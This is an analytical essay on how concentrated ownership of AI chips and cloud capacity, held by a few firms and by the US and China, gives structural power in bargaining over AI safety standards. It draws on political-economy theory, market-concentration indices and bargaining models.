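# Compute concentration as structural power in AI safety bargaining

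## What structural power, compute and safety bargaining mean

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A few firms and two states, the United States and China, control most of it. Writers on AI governance want to know how that control affects who can impose or refuse safety standards, which are requirements on how companies develop and release AI. They often describe the control as structural power, a term from political economy for the power to shape the conditions under which others must choose, without having to give them orders.

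### From chip design to training run

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. The chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, because AI models need little other arithmetic. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs. The finest layers require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

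Finished chips go into servers, and data centres house thousands of servers. The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them), keep some of the capacity for themselves and rent out the rest over the internet as the cloud. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity and cooling water, and Ereli (2026) points out in *The Compute Hierarchy* that a shortage of either can keep a country out of AI production however much money it has.

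The frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is at the end of this chain. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data. The model makes a prediction, the software measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast links, which scattered ordinary computers lack. After the run, the lab still needs compute to run experiments for the next model and to answer users. A lab that loses its compute cannot train a new model or serve the customers whose payments fund it.

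Labs can get more out of the compute they have. Ereli credits the Chinese lab DeepSeek with performance comparable to the frontier at a fraction of Western training costs. Such efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given result, but a rival who learns the same methods and owns more chips can usually go further. Compute gives its holders bargaining power because methods spread quickly, while a chip plant takes years to build.

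### Relational and structural power

In *States and Markets*, the political economist Susan Strange (1988) distinguished two kinds of power. Relational power lets one party get another to do what it would not otherwise do, as when Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory in 1940. Structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Whoever has it can change the choices open to others, by adding opportunities or attaching costs and risks, without having to press anyone towards a particular choice.

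Strange's example is oil. In the 1950s and 1960s, the governments of oil-producing states were free to turn the big oil companies away, but most could not seriously consider it. The companies controlled production and marketing, and they offered royalties far larger than any other income those governments could hope for. The balance shifted only after the producing states had learned the oil business themselves and built up financial strength from the royalties, and even then their challenge was partial.

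In Strange's account, structural power has four sources. Security is the ability to protect people from violence or expose them to it. Production is control over what people make and how they make it. Finance is control over credit, which matters because modern economies invest with credit instead of waiting for savings to accumulate. Knowledge includes beliefs, ideas and technology, and the people who control others' access to it hold power over it. Strange pictured the four as the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the other three, with none permanently at the bottom.

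Ereli proposes compute as a fifth structure, or more precisely as the material base on which the other four increasingly rest. Strange's own scheme suggests that it is a secondary structure. She put energy, trade and transport in that category, which the four basic structures shape, and compute seems much like energy. It is a means of production that its owners build with borrowed money and investors' capital and sell abroad only as far as governments allow, and it yields knowledge to whoever can afford enough of it. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, likewise locates structural power over AI in finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as in models and data.

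If compute underlies everything else, its owners should win most of their bargains, but if it is secondary, a government or a lender can take away their advantage from outside. The history of American export controls favours the second view. Nvidia dominated its market but could not protect its sales to China. As Ereli recounts, it sold modified, slower chips there after the rules of October 2022, and the government then tightened the rules to stop it.

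### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Farrell and Newman (2019) built on Strange's idea and tied it to the structure of networks. They use the term weaponized interdependence for cases where cross-border business runs through a few hubs and a government with authority over one uses that hub against others. Companies create the hubs for commercial reasons, since scale makes a service cheaper and each new user makes it more useful to the next, and governments discover the political use later. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition by the bargaining advantage it yields.

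The advantage lets a government watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) and limit or penalise others' use of it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. In the 1990s SWIFT refused to share its records with public authorities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded them by subpoena, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. American officials used the records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, partly under American pressure, the European Union forbade SWIFT to serve listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Ending the ban became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the eventual deal included it.

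Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a hub, a government needs jurisdiction over it and also laws and agencies fit for the purpose. On the internet, the United States could oblige its companies to hand over data (the panopticon effect), but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off (the chokepoint effect). Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, governments may have to act together, as the United States and the EU did over Iran. Other powers can also gain chokepoints, and *The Weaponized World Economy* in Foreign Affairs describes a United States that now has to defend itself against them.

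Ereli calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects, though the description fits the cloud better than chips. A cloud owner knows its customers, meters their use and can close an account at once. A chip seller can refuse the next shipment, but chips already in a foreign data centre keep running, and the seller learns nothing about their use unless the maker has built in some means of tracking. Control of chips therefore mainly affects how fast a buyer can grow, whereas control of the cloud affects what a customer can do now.

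### The dependence of governments on business

A separate line of work starts from companies. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a special position in any market democracy. Private firms decide whether to invest and hire, and a government's chances of re-election depend on those decisions, so ministers anticipate what business wants. Lindblom thought business could also manipulate citizens' opinions. But Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, stress that he did not think business always won. He held that the two sides negotiate, because governments have things business needs, above all control of policy and a legitimacy that companies lack.

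Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who revived the idea of structural power after the 2008 financial crisis, put this mutual dependence at its core. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), he argues that structural power is neither automatic nor certain to prevail. The standard example is the bank rescues of 2008. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke compared the United States with Britain, where the government wanted the whole industry to take new capital. HSBC blocked the British plan. A summary of the research on an LSE blog explains that HSBC could defy the government because it depended less on its home market than American banks did on theirs. No healthy large bank in the United States could credibly defy the regulators, and American taxpayers ended up with a share of the gains.

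### Where the predictions conflict

These accounts differ in their predictions of who could enforce a demand, and none of them settles what a powerful party will want. A government able to force testing on its labs can equally use its position to shield them from foreign demands for testing.

The two lines of reasoning differ most over the United States government and the labs under its law. On Farrell and Newman's reasoning, the government should be able to demand a great deal if Congress and the agencies supply the legal means, because Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies are American. On Lindblom's, it should hesitate, because it wants the investment that data centres bring. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, add that states are racing to secure AI as a national asset, which gives them another reason not to burden their own firms.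 Culpepper has noticed the same split in older research, where scholars of domestic politics describe an American state controlled by big business, while scholars of international politics describe a powerful state that pursues banks across borders. He finds a good deal of truth in both. The bailouts suggest that we can judge particular cases by asking where a firm earns its money and whether it could credibly threaten to leave.

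The accounts also disagree about the power of governments that have many customers but few chips. Farrell and Newman hold that a state without control over hubs cannot use chokepoint or panopticon effects, and they treat market size as a different source of power. Culpepper treats market size as central, since firms' future income depends on access to markets that states regulate. A country that imports many AI services but has no frontier lab is therefore weak on Farrell and Newman's account, though quite possibly strong on Culpepper's.

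In Farrell and Newman's account, governments mostly use the companies that run hubs to put pressure on others. Susan Strange thought that companies hold structural power in their own right. Someone who follows her would expect a compute supplier, such as a cloud owner, to set conditions for a lab without any government asking it to, though those conditions might not concern safety.

### What the parties bargain over

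Strange advised analysts to look for the key bargains in any situation, many of them unspoken, and to ask which might change. Safety bargaining is a network of such bargains, open or tacit, over which safety standards apply to AI, who they apply to, who checks compliance and who pays. The parties are the frontier labs, the chip makers and cloud owners that supply them, the governments that host the labs or the owners of their compute, and the states that have no frontier compute. The United States and China also bargain with each other. Strange warned that deals between governments depend on deals at home, so a promise by either country is worth little if its own companies can block it.

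The standards include testing before release, outside audits, incident reporting and, at their most demanding, a pause in development. Much of the argument is about details. A lab may accept testing but want to choose the tester, or accept an audit but want to keep the results private. Small developers may want an exemption that large ones resent. In return for accepting standards, the other side can offer chips, building permits, public contracts, market access or a promise to leave a company alone. Some bargains are never written down, as when a ministry drafts no law as long as labs publish their test results, and the labs publish with that in mind.

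A demand is heard when the party that receives it acknowledges it, for instance with a seat at a summit or a line in a declaration. It is met when that party does something it would not otherwise have done, or accepts a check that it cannot quietly drop. Many demands are heard but not met. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. Many governments have not even been heard. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred were party to none. A seat would not guarantee them much because, as Chesterman notes, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards.

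### Evidence for a power that is hard to see

A long-standing objection to the concept of structural power is that nobody can observe it directly. Srivastava and Bullock rate it less observable than instrumental power, which covers lobbying and other direct influence, and Marsh and colleagues ask how anyone could establish that a power exists if it works on people without their noticing. The reasoning easily becomes circular. If a government drops a safety rule, an analyst could credit the labs' structural power with the dropped rule as the only evidence, but if the rule survived, the analyst could still say that the labs had chosen not to use their power. Culpepper concedes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business lost.

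An analyst can avoid circular reasoning by measuring dependence before looking at the outcome. The measures are what share of a lab's compute comes from one supplier, how long it would take to replace that supplier, and how much of the lab's revenue comes from one country. The claim can then be tested, because if it is true, outcomes should vary with dependence.

Changed behaviour is the plainest evidence of structural power. In 2018, when the United States threatened sanctions and the EU resisted them, SWIFT again cut off important Iranian banks, but its motive is open to dispute because it said publicly that it acted to keep the financial system stable. Changed terms are better evidence when two otherwise similar bargains differ in who depends on whom, as in the British and American bailouts, although two countries always differ in other ways too, including in public pressure. *Structural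 power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) argues that business can prevail through either structural or instrumental power, but that popular mobilisation can counteract both, so a safety rule that passes over the labs' objections does not prove that they had no structural power.

Demands that governments never make are possibly the most important evidence of structural power, but they are also the hardest to use. Woll (2016) found that differences in lobbying could not explain why some countries' bank rescues were more favourable to the banks than others, and concluded that finance was strongest when it stayed collectively inactive. Companies that stay quiet may therefore be powerful. But a government may also make no demand because it is content or has not thought about the matter. To count its silence as evidence, an analyst needs something like a draft or a minute showing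 that officials wanted an audit requirement and dropped it for fear of losing chips or investment. It would also help to find a similar but less dependent government that did make the demand. Marsh and colleagues point out that people interpret their interests through the ideas they hold, so a minister may also give way to a threat that no company would have carried out.

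## How concentrated compute is, from lithography to frontier labs

Anyone who wants to measure dependence on compute has to start by counting the suppliers at each step between a lithography machine and a trained model. Economists usually summarise such counts with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

s₁ is one firm's share in per cent, s₂ the next firm's, and so on. A monopolist with 100% gives an HHI of 10,000, while ten firms with 10% each give 1,000. Because the shares are squared, one large firm raises the index far more than several small ones with the same combined share. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

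American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, the score of a market split equally among about 5.6 firms. Their 2023 merger guidelines lowered the threshold from 2,500, and The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies kept those guidelines under the second Trump administration.

### The index at each layer

The economist Piyush Akimitsu, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calculated or collected the HHI for each layer of AI production, as of July 2026.

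| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

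Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a working unit. For some other steps, Akimitsu gives only the largest share. One firm supplies about 86% of AI chips, which alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at about 7,400 (86²). Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips.

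Some of these values are more reliable than others. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so its value is 10,000 by definition. The packaging value rests on a trade analyst's estimate. Akimitsu does not square the shares of small firms that a source groups together, so this value is just 90², which is a minimum. The cloud value measures revenue, which is only a proxy for installed chips.

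The data on model use are the weakest. The shares come from one day on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. They exclude people who use ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app. Chinese companies' models received about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic that day, but this may not match their share of AI use worldwide. The difference in concentration between the two ends of the chain is large enough that such errors would not erase it. It is much less certain that models are less concentrated than the cloud.

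### Why upstream markets have fewer firms

Many upstream steps, those that supply inputs to other firms, are very expensive to enter. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes the most advanced chip plants as some of the costliest production facilities in the world, and only a company with very large sales can earn back the investment. In lithography, Nikon and Canon have not managed to bring an EUV machine to market. ASML has bought makers of light sources and taken a 24.9% stake in a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts, so a newcomer would have to find or build a network of specialist suppliers as well as a machine. A rival to Nvidia would also have to overcome the advantage of CUDA, the software that lets AI programs use Nvidia's chips efficiently, which has in effect become the industry standard.

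Incumbents also benefit from experience. Where unit costs fall as cumulative output grows, a latecomer with the same technology starts with higher costs than the incumbent. Akimitsu finds this pattern in the minerals that chips depend on. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, for an HHI of 9,804, although gallium occurs wherever there is bauxite (aluminium ore). Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. China also refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves. For copper, graphite, cobalt and rare earths, the HHI is lowest for reserves, higher for mining and highest for refining. Because investment produced this concentration, other countries could in principle undo it by investing too, but that would take years.

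Concentration does not rise smoothly. Copper mining scores 1,206, lower than cloud computing. Electricity has no dominant seller, but access to it determines who can build a data centre, because a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. The index measures only market shares, so it does not capture this delay.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates who owns the world's AI compute. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of the chips being counted. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing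 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

There is no register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It uses each maker's revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips the maker has sold, then divides them among the buyers. It relies heavily on Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and on financial analysts' estimates of what each one buys. It checks the result against the buyers' capital spending. For 2025 it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. To show the uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges and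 reports the median and a 90% interval.

Some of the estimates' inputs are based on limited data, especially for Oracle and for the period before 2024. The estimates leave out smuggled chips, and they count a chip when it is sold, which can be months before it runs. An earlier Epoch AI release estimated that the five companies' share had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the increase is better established than the size of the share.

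Compute use is distributed differently from ownership, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used in December 2025 for research, training and answering users. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
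|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier), from which outsiders can estimate its chip count fairly directly. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wider ranges because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between the lab and other uses. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is therefore uncertain.

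The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized firms and well above the American threshold. But the HHI for five firms can't be lower than 2,000, so most of that result comes from counting only five. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five labs' 6.1 million would be 38% of that. When their shares are measured against the world total, the labs contribute only about 325 points to the HHI (0.383² × 2,219). If chips take six months to go into service instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the labs' contribution rises to about 580.

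Both figures are minimums because they treat all other users as tiny. Some of those users are large, and part of the remaining compute runs Google's and Meta's own advertising systems. Which market to measure depends on the bargain. Someone writing a rule for the largest training runs deals with a handful of labs, whereas a cloud owner who loses a lab as a customer can seek other customers among everyone else who wants chips.

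The ranking may already be out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of compute added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so the chips in the December 2025 estimates are probably now less than half of the total. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic has also agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that many from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table would raise the HHI among the five labs to about 2,360, even though ownership of the chips would not change.

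### Four kinds of control

Controlling compute can mean owning chips, using them, making them, or having legal authority over anyone who does any of these. Different parties have the most control under each meaning.

Google owns the most compute, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are the next largest owners. These companies decide who gets their capacity once a contract runs out. OpenAI owns little compute, but it probably used more than any other lab at the end of 2025. Labs that use compute choose which models to train and release, and most safety standards target those choices.

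ASML, TSMC and Nvidia lead in making chips and decide who gets the next machines or chips, though none of them is a leading owner or user. The size of Nvidia's lead depends on which chips one counts. The OECD puts its share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, at more than 80%. That figure excludes Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates made up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The growth of TPUs weakens Nvidia more than TSMC, whose management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology. Google is the only company near the top as an owner, user and designer of chips.

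The US government has legal authority over Nvidia, the five hyperscalers and all five labs in the table, while ASML is under Dutch law and TSMC is under Taiwan's. Frontier model development is much more concentrated by country than by firm. In Akimitsu's count of frontier models, the HHI by developer stays near 500, but the HHI by the developer's country rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, though the 2026 value covers only 23 models released up to July. Many organisations build these models, but nearly all of them are under US or Chinese authority. In 2025 Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American ones (79 against 68), with far less compute.

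Two governments can also have authority over the same chips, because American hyperscalers often build abroad. Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes a very large campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with American companies. The chips would be in the UAE, but American law would still bind some of the operators.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

A common estimate is that the United States and China have about 90% of the world's compute for frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on states that rely on foreign AI, says the two countries "control" that share. It cites *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index claims only that 90% of this computing power is located in the two countries.

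The number probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that about 75% of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, although the researchers checked the national shares against other evidence and thought them robust. They also warned that a machine's location doesn't show who owns it or has access to it, so the data can't fully support the word "control".

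Newer figures are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, for a total of 82%. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

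The American share is thus close to three-quarters by location, and the five hyperscalers own almost as much. Estimates of the Chinese share range from 5 to 15%, depending on the method and date. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The comparison also depends on the unit. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China has a fifth of the American total when measured in 16-bit arithmetic, but about an eighth in H100-equivalents (110,000 against 850,000), which favour chips that can calculate at lower precision.

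A different 90% figure appears in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The report cites Oxford researchers' finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. This figure counts data centres by the nationality of the operator, wherever the buildings are, and doesn't measure how many chips they contain.

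### Whether concentration means power

Many economists would object to inferring power from any of these numbers. Their argument, which Akimitsu sets out citing Carl Shapiro among others, is that a firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals, and that it cannot raise prices if others can easily enter the market or if its customers are powerful themselves. Measured concentration also depends on how one defines the market. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, and another found that it fell in narrowly defined markets between 1994 and 2019.

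Akimitsu replies that a concentration figure is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard. EUV lithography, advanced packaging and gallium refining are single steps that a chip maker cannot replace, so a high HHI there reflects a real bottleneck. Power over such a step also need not involve prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a doubled price would hardly matter to Nvidia. However, a chip maker that could get no gallium could not make the chips that need it.

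That argument is convincing for lithography but weaker for AI chips, where Google has shown that a large enough customer can design its own. It is weaker still for the cloud, where the big labs rent from several companies at once. The reply also leaves out the buyers, as Akimitsu partly concedes. Nvidia earns about half of its data-centre revenue from five customers, at least three of which design AI chips themselves. An HHI for chip sellers does not measure this concentration among buyers.

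## How control of compute turns into leverage, and when it fails

A compute supplier's leverage is the concession it can obtain because the buyer would be worse off refusing than agreeing. The buyer first comes to depend on the supplier's compute, then the supplier threatens to withhold it and the buyer believes the threat. The supplier then makes a demand, such as outside testing of each new model, and the buyer either accepts or leaves for its next best source.

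Suppose a lab's project is worth 100 with a particular supplier's compute, after the lab pays for it, and 40 without it. The 40 is the lab's outside option, what it gets if the bargain fails. The lab would accept safety conditions that reduce the project's value by up to 60, the difference between 100 and 40. Conditions that reduced it by 70 would leave the lab with 30, so it would do better to walk away.

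### Dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out this logic for states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's pressure on its neighbours in mind. A country's trading partners benefit from the trade, so they will make concessions to keep it, and larger ones if they would struggle to find other markets or suppliers. Nobody has to plan this, and Hirschman thought that even "harmless" trade between large and small countries could become a source of power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index goes back to the same book, where Hirschman used it to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners.

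Hirschman also described a supply effect, in which a country can use trade to build up stocks and shift its business towards reliable partners, making it harder to pressure. An article on interest.co.nz attributes today's stockpiling of rare earths and attempts at self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the same motive. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later came to doubt that trade gave states as much influence as his earlier book had implied.

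The political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish two kinds of dependence in *Power and interdependence*, first published in 1977. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from a change before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is how much it still suffers after adjusting. In the example, a lab that loses the supplier's compute today loses 60, which is its sensitivity. Given time, it could spend 20 on other chips and on rewriting its software to raise its outside option from 40 to 75. It would then have 55 left after the expense, a loss of 45, which is its vulnerability.

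The supplier also depends on the customer, whose business it would lose. Keohane and Nye argue that power comes from one side depending less on the relationship than the other.

### How the two sides divide the gains

A lab that would accept conditions costing up to 60 will not necessarily have to. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for where two rational bargainers will settle. Applied to the lab and its supplier, the Nash bargaining solution is the value of c that makes this product as large as possible:

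(V − c − d)^(1 − w) × (c + L)^w

V is the project's value to the lab with the supplier's compute (100), d is the lab's outside option (40), and c is what the safety conditions cost the lab. L is what the supplier would lose if the deal fell through, mainly sales it could not replace. The first bracket is therefore the lab's gain from agreeing and the second is the supplier's. For simplicity, the second bracket assumes that each unit of cost to the lab is worth one unit to the supplier. The weight w, between 0 and 1, stands for the supplier's bargaining skill and patience. The solution is:

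c = w(V − d) − (1 − w)L

If the supplier can make a final offer that the lab must take or leave, w is 1 and the conditions cost the lab 60. With equal weights (w = ½), c is half the difference between what the lab would lose and what the supplier would lose, so the formula expresses Keohane and Nye's asymmetry as a number. The conditions then cost 30 if the supplier would lose nothing and 20 if it would lose 20 in sales. If it would lose 60, it gets no conditions. If it would lose more than 60, c is negative, which means the lab can extract a concession from the supplier.

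The formula assumes that the lab falls back on its alternative as soon as talks stall. Sometimes the lab can use its alternative only by ending the talks for good, and both sides get nothing while talks continue. Bargaining theorists then treat the outside option as a floor on what the lab will accept. Two equal bargainers would start from an even split of the 100, so the lab would keep 50 and accept conditions that cost 50. An outside option of 40 would not change that, because the lab already gets more than 40. An outside option of 75 would push the cost of the conditions down to 25. A mediocre alternative may therefore not improve a lab's terms, even though it would leave the lab better off if talks collapsed.

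*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) raises a more basic objection, arguing that asymmetric dependence does not give the less dependent side political influence. The two sides also bargain over money, and the stronger side will already have used its advantage there. To get a political concession as well, it must give up some of the money, and both sides must prefer that exchange to a bargain over money alone. Whether they do has nothing to do with which side is more dependent. The article concludes that a large state already setting its most profitable tariff has no trade influence left.

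In the example, the lab can accept conditions that cost it up to 60 only because the supplier's price leaves it a gain of 60. If the supplier raised its price by 60, the lab would be no better off than with its alternative. Any safety condition that cost the lab 10 would then require a price cut of 10, and the supplier would gain only if it valued the condition at more than 10. The objection is strong against a cloud owner that sets its own prices but weaker against a government that licenses other companies' sales, because the government can attach conditions to whatever gains those companies have left their customers.

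### How a state combines its threats

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define a dominant state's power over a target in the same way as the 60 in the example. It is what the target has if it keeps access and faces no demands, minus what it has if the state carries out its threat. For a threat to stop selling certain goods, they calculate this loss as:

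loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on those goods. σ measures how easily the target can replace one input with another. β, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds when all inputs increase together. The loss is a logarithm, so it describes a proportional fall in output. With σ at 2 and β close to 1, a target that spends 60% of its budget on the withheld goods keeps 40% of its output, as the lab does. If σ is 4 instead, it keeps 74%.

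The formula holds only for σ above 1. When σ is 1 or below, losing any single input stops production, however little the target spent on it, which is why gallium can matter so much to chip makers. For threats involving advanced chips, Clayton and colleagues give three conditions: the United States controls a large share of the world's technology, other chips are worse substitutes, and chips greatly affect the threatened firms' productivity.

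States can also combine threats. If the state that controls the lab's compute could also bar the lab from dollar payments, and losing both would leave the lab with 10, the most it would concede would rise from 60 to 90.

Combined threats can also help a buyer obtain goods that a supplier would otherwise refuse to sell it, an effect central to the theory in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). In the model, suppliers deliver before the buyer pays, courts cannot fully enforce the debt, and a buyer who cheats a supplier loses that supplier's future business. Suppose a lab could gain 30 by cheating a chip maker whose future business is worth only 20 to it. The chip maker foresees this and does not sell. The lab could gain 10 by cheating its cloud provider, whose future business is worth 40, so the cloud provider is safe. If a state gets both suppliers to drop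 the lab for cheating either one, the lab would gain 40 by cheating both but lose 60 in future business. It therefore deals honestly with both, and the chip maker can safely sell to it.

The joint threat makes possible a sale that would not otherwise happen, and the state can claim part of the lab's gain in return. In the model, a state never does worse by combining all the threats it can. A state could similarly back a safety agreement by making chips, cloud capacity and payments all depend on whether a lab keeps its promise to test.

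The state must also decide whom to threaten. To keep advanced lithography machines out of China, for example, the United States could press either ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this example to compare firms and governments as targets. Small firms are in one respect easier to coerce than governments. When a firm gives up a rival power's technology, it becomes less useful to the firms still using it, so they give in more easily too. Each firm considers only its own costs and ignores this effect, whereas a government takes it into account.

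A government has to consider everyone in its economy who would suffer if foreign compute were cut off. Suppose that without American cloud services, a country's banks and hospitals would lose 50 and its only AI lab would lose 10. If the lab would lose 30 by complying with a safety condition, it would rather give up the cloud services. Its government, facing a total loss of 60, might impose the condition anyway. This matters for safety standards because the organisations that depend most on foreign compute may not be the ones that train the riskiest models.

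### The commitment problem

In the first version of the example, the lab could not improve its outside option. If the lab can instead spend 20 to raise that option's value to 75, it has good reason to do so when it expects the supplier to demand 60, which would leave it with 40. Once the lab has spent the 20, the supplier can demand no more than 25, because the lab would refuse anything larger. The lab ends up with 55, which is the project's 100 less 25 for the supplier's conditions and 20 for improving the outside option.

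A demand for 45 would also leave the lab with 55, and the lab would not have to build an alternative. The lab therefore gains nothing by preparing to leave if the demand is 45 or less. At exactly 45 it is indifferent, and the example assumes that it stays. The 45 is also the lab's vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense.

| Situation | Cost of conditions | Spent on the alternative | Left for the lab |
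|---|---|---|---|
| Lab cannot prepare, supplier demands 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Lab expects a demand for 60 and prepares | 25 | 20 | 55 |
| Supplier binds itself to a limit of 45 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

A spoken promise to stop at 45 would not help the supplier. Once the lab had passed up the chance to prepare, the supplier could raise its demand to 60 and the lab would have to accept. The lab knows this, so it spends the 20 to prepare despite the promise. The most the supplier can get then falls from a possible 45 to 25, because nothing stops it from raising its demand later. If it could bind itself to a limit between 25 and 45, both sides would be better off.

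This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to help explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would. Buyers of compute have commitment problems too, because a lab may promise to test its models in exchange for chips and then stop testing once the chips arrive. The supplier's commitment problem is worst when an alternative takes years to build, as a chip plant does. If the lab could switch within weeks, it would not have to act beforehand and could leave if the supplier broke its promise.

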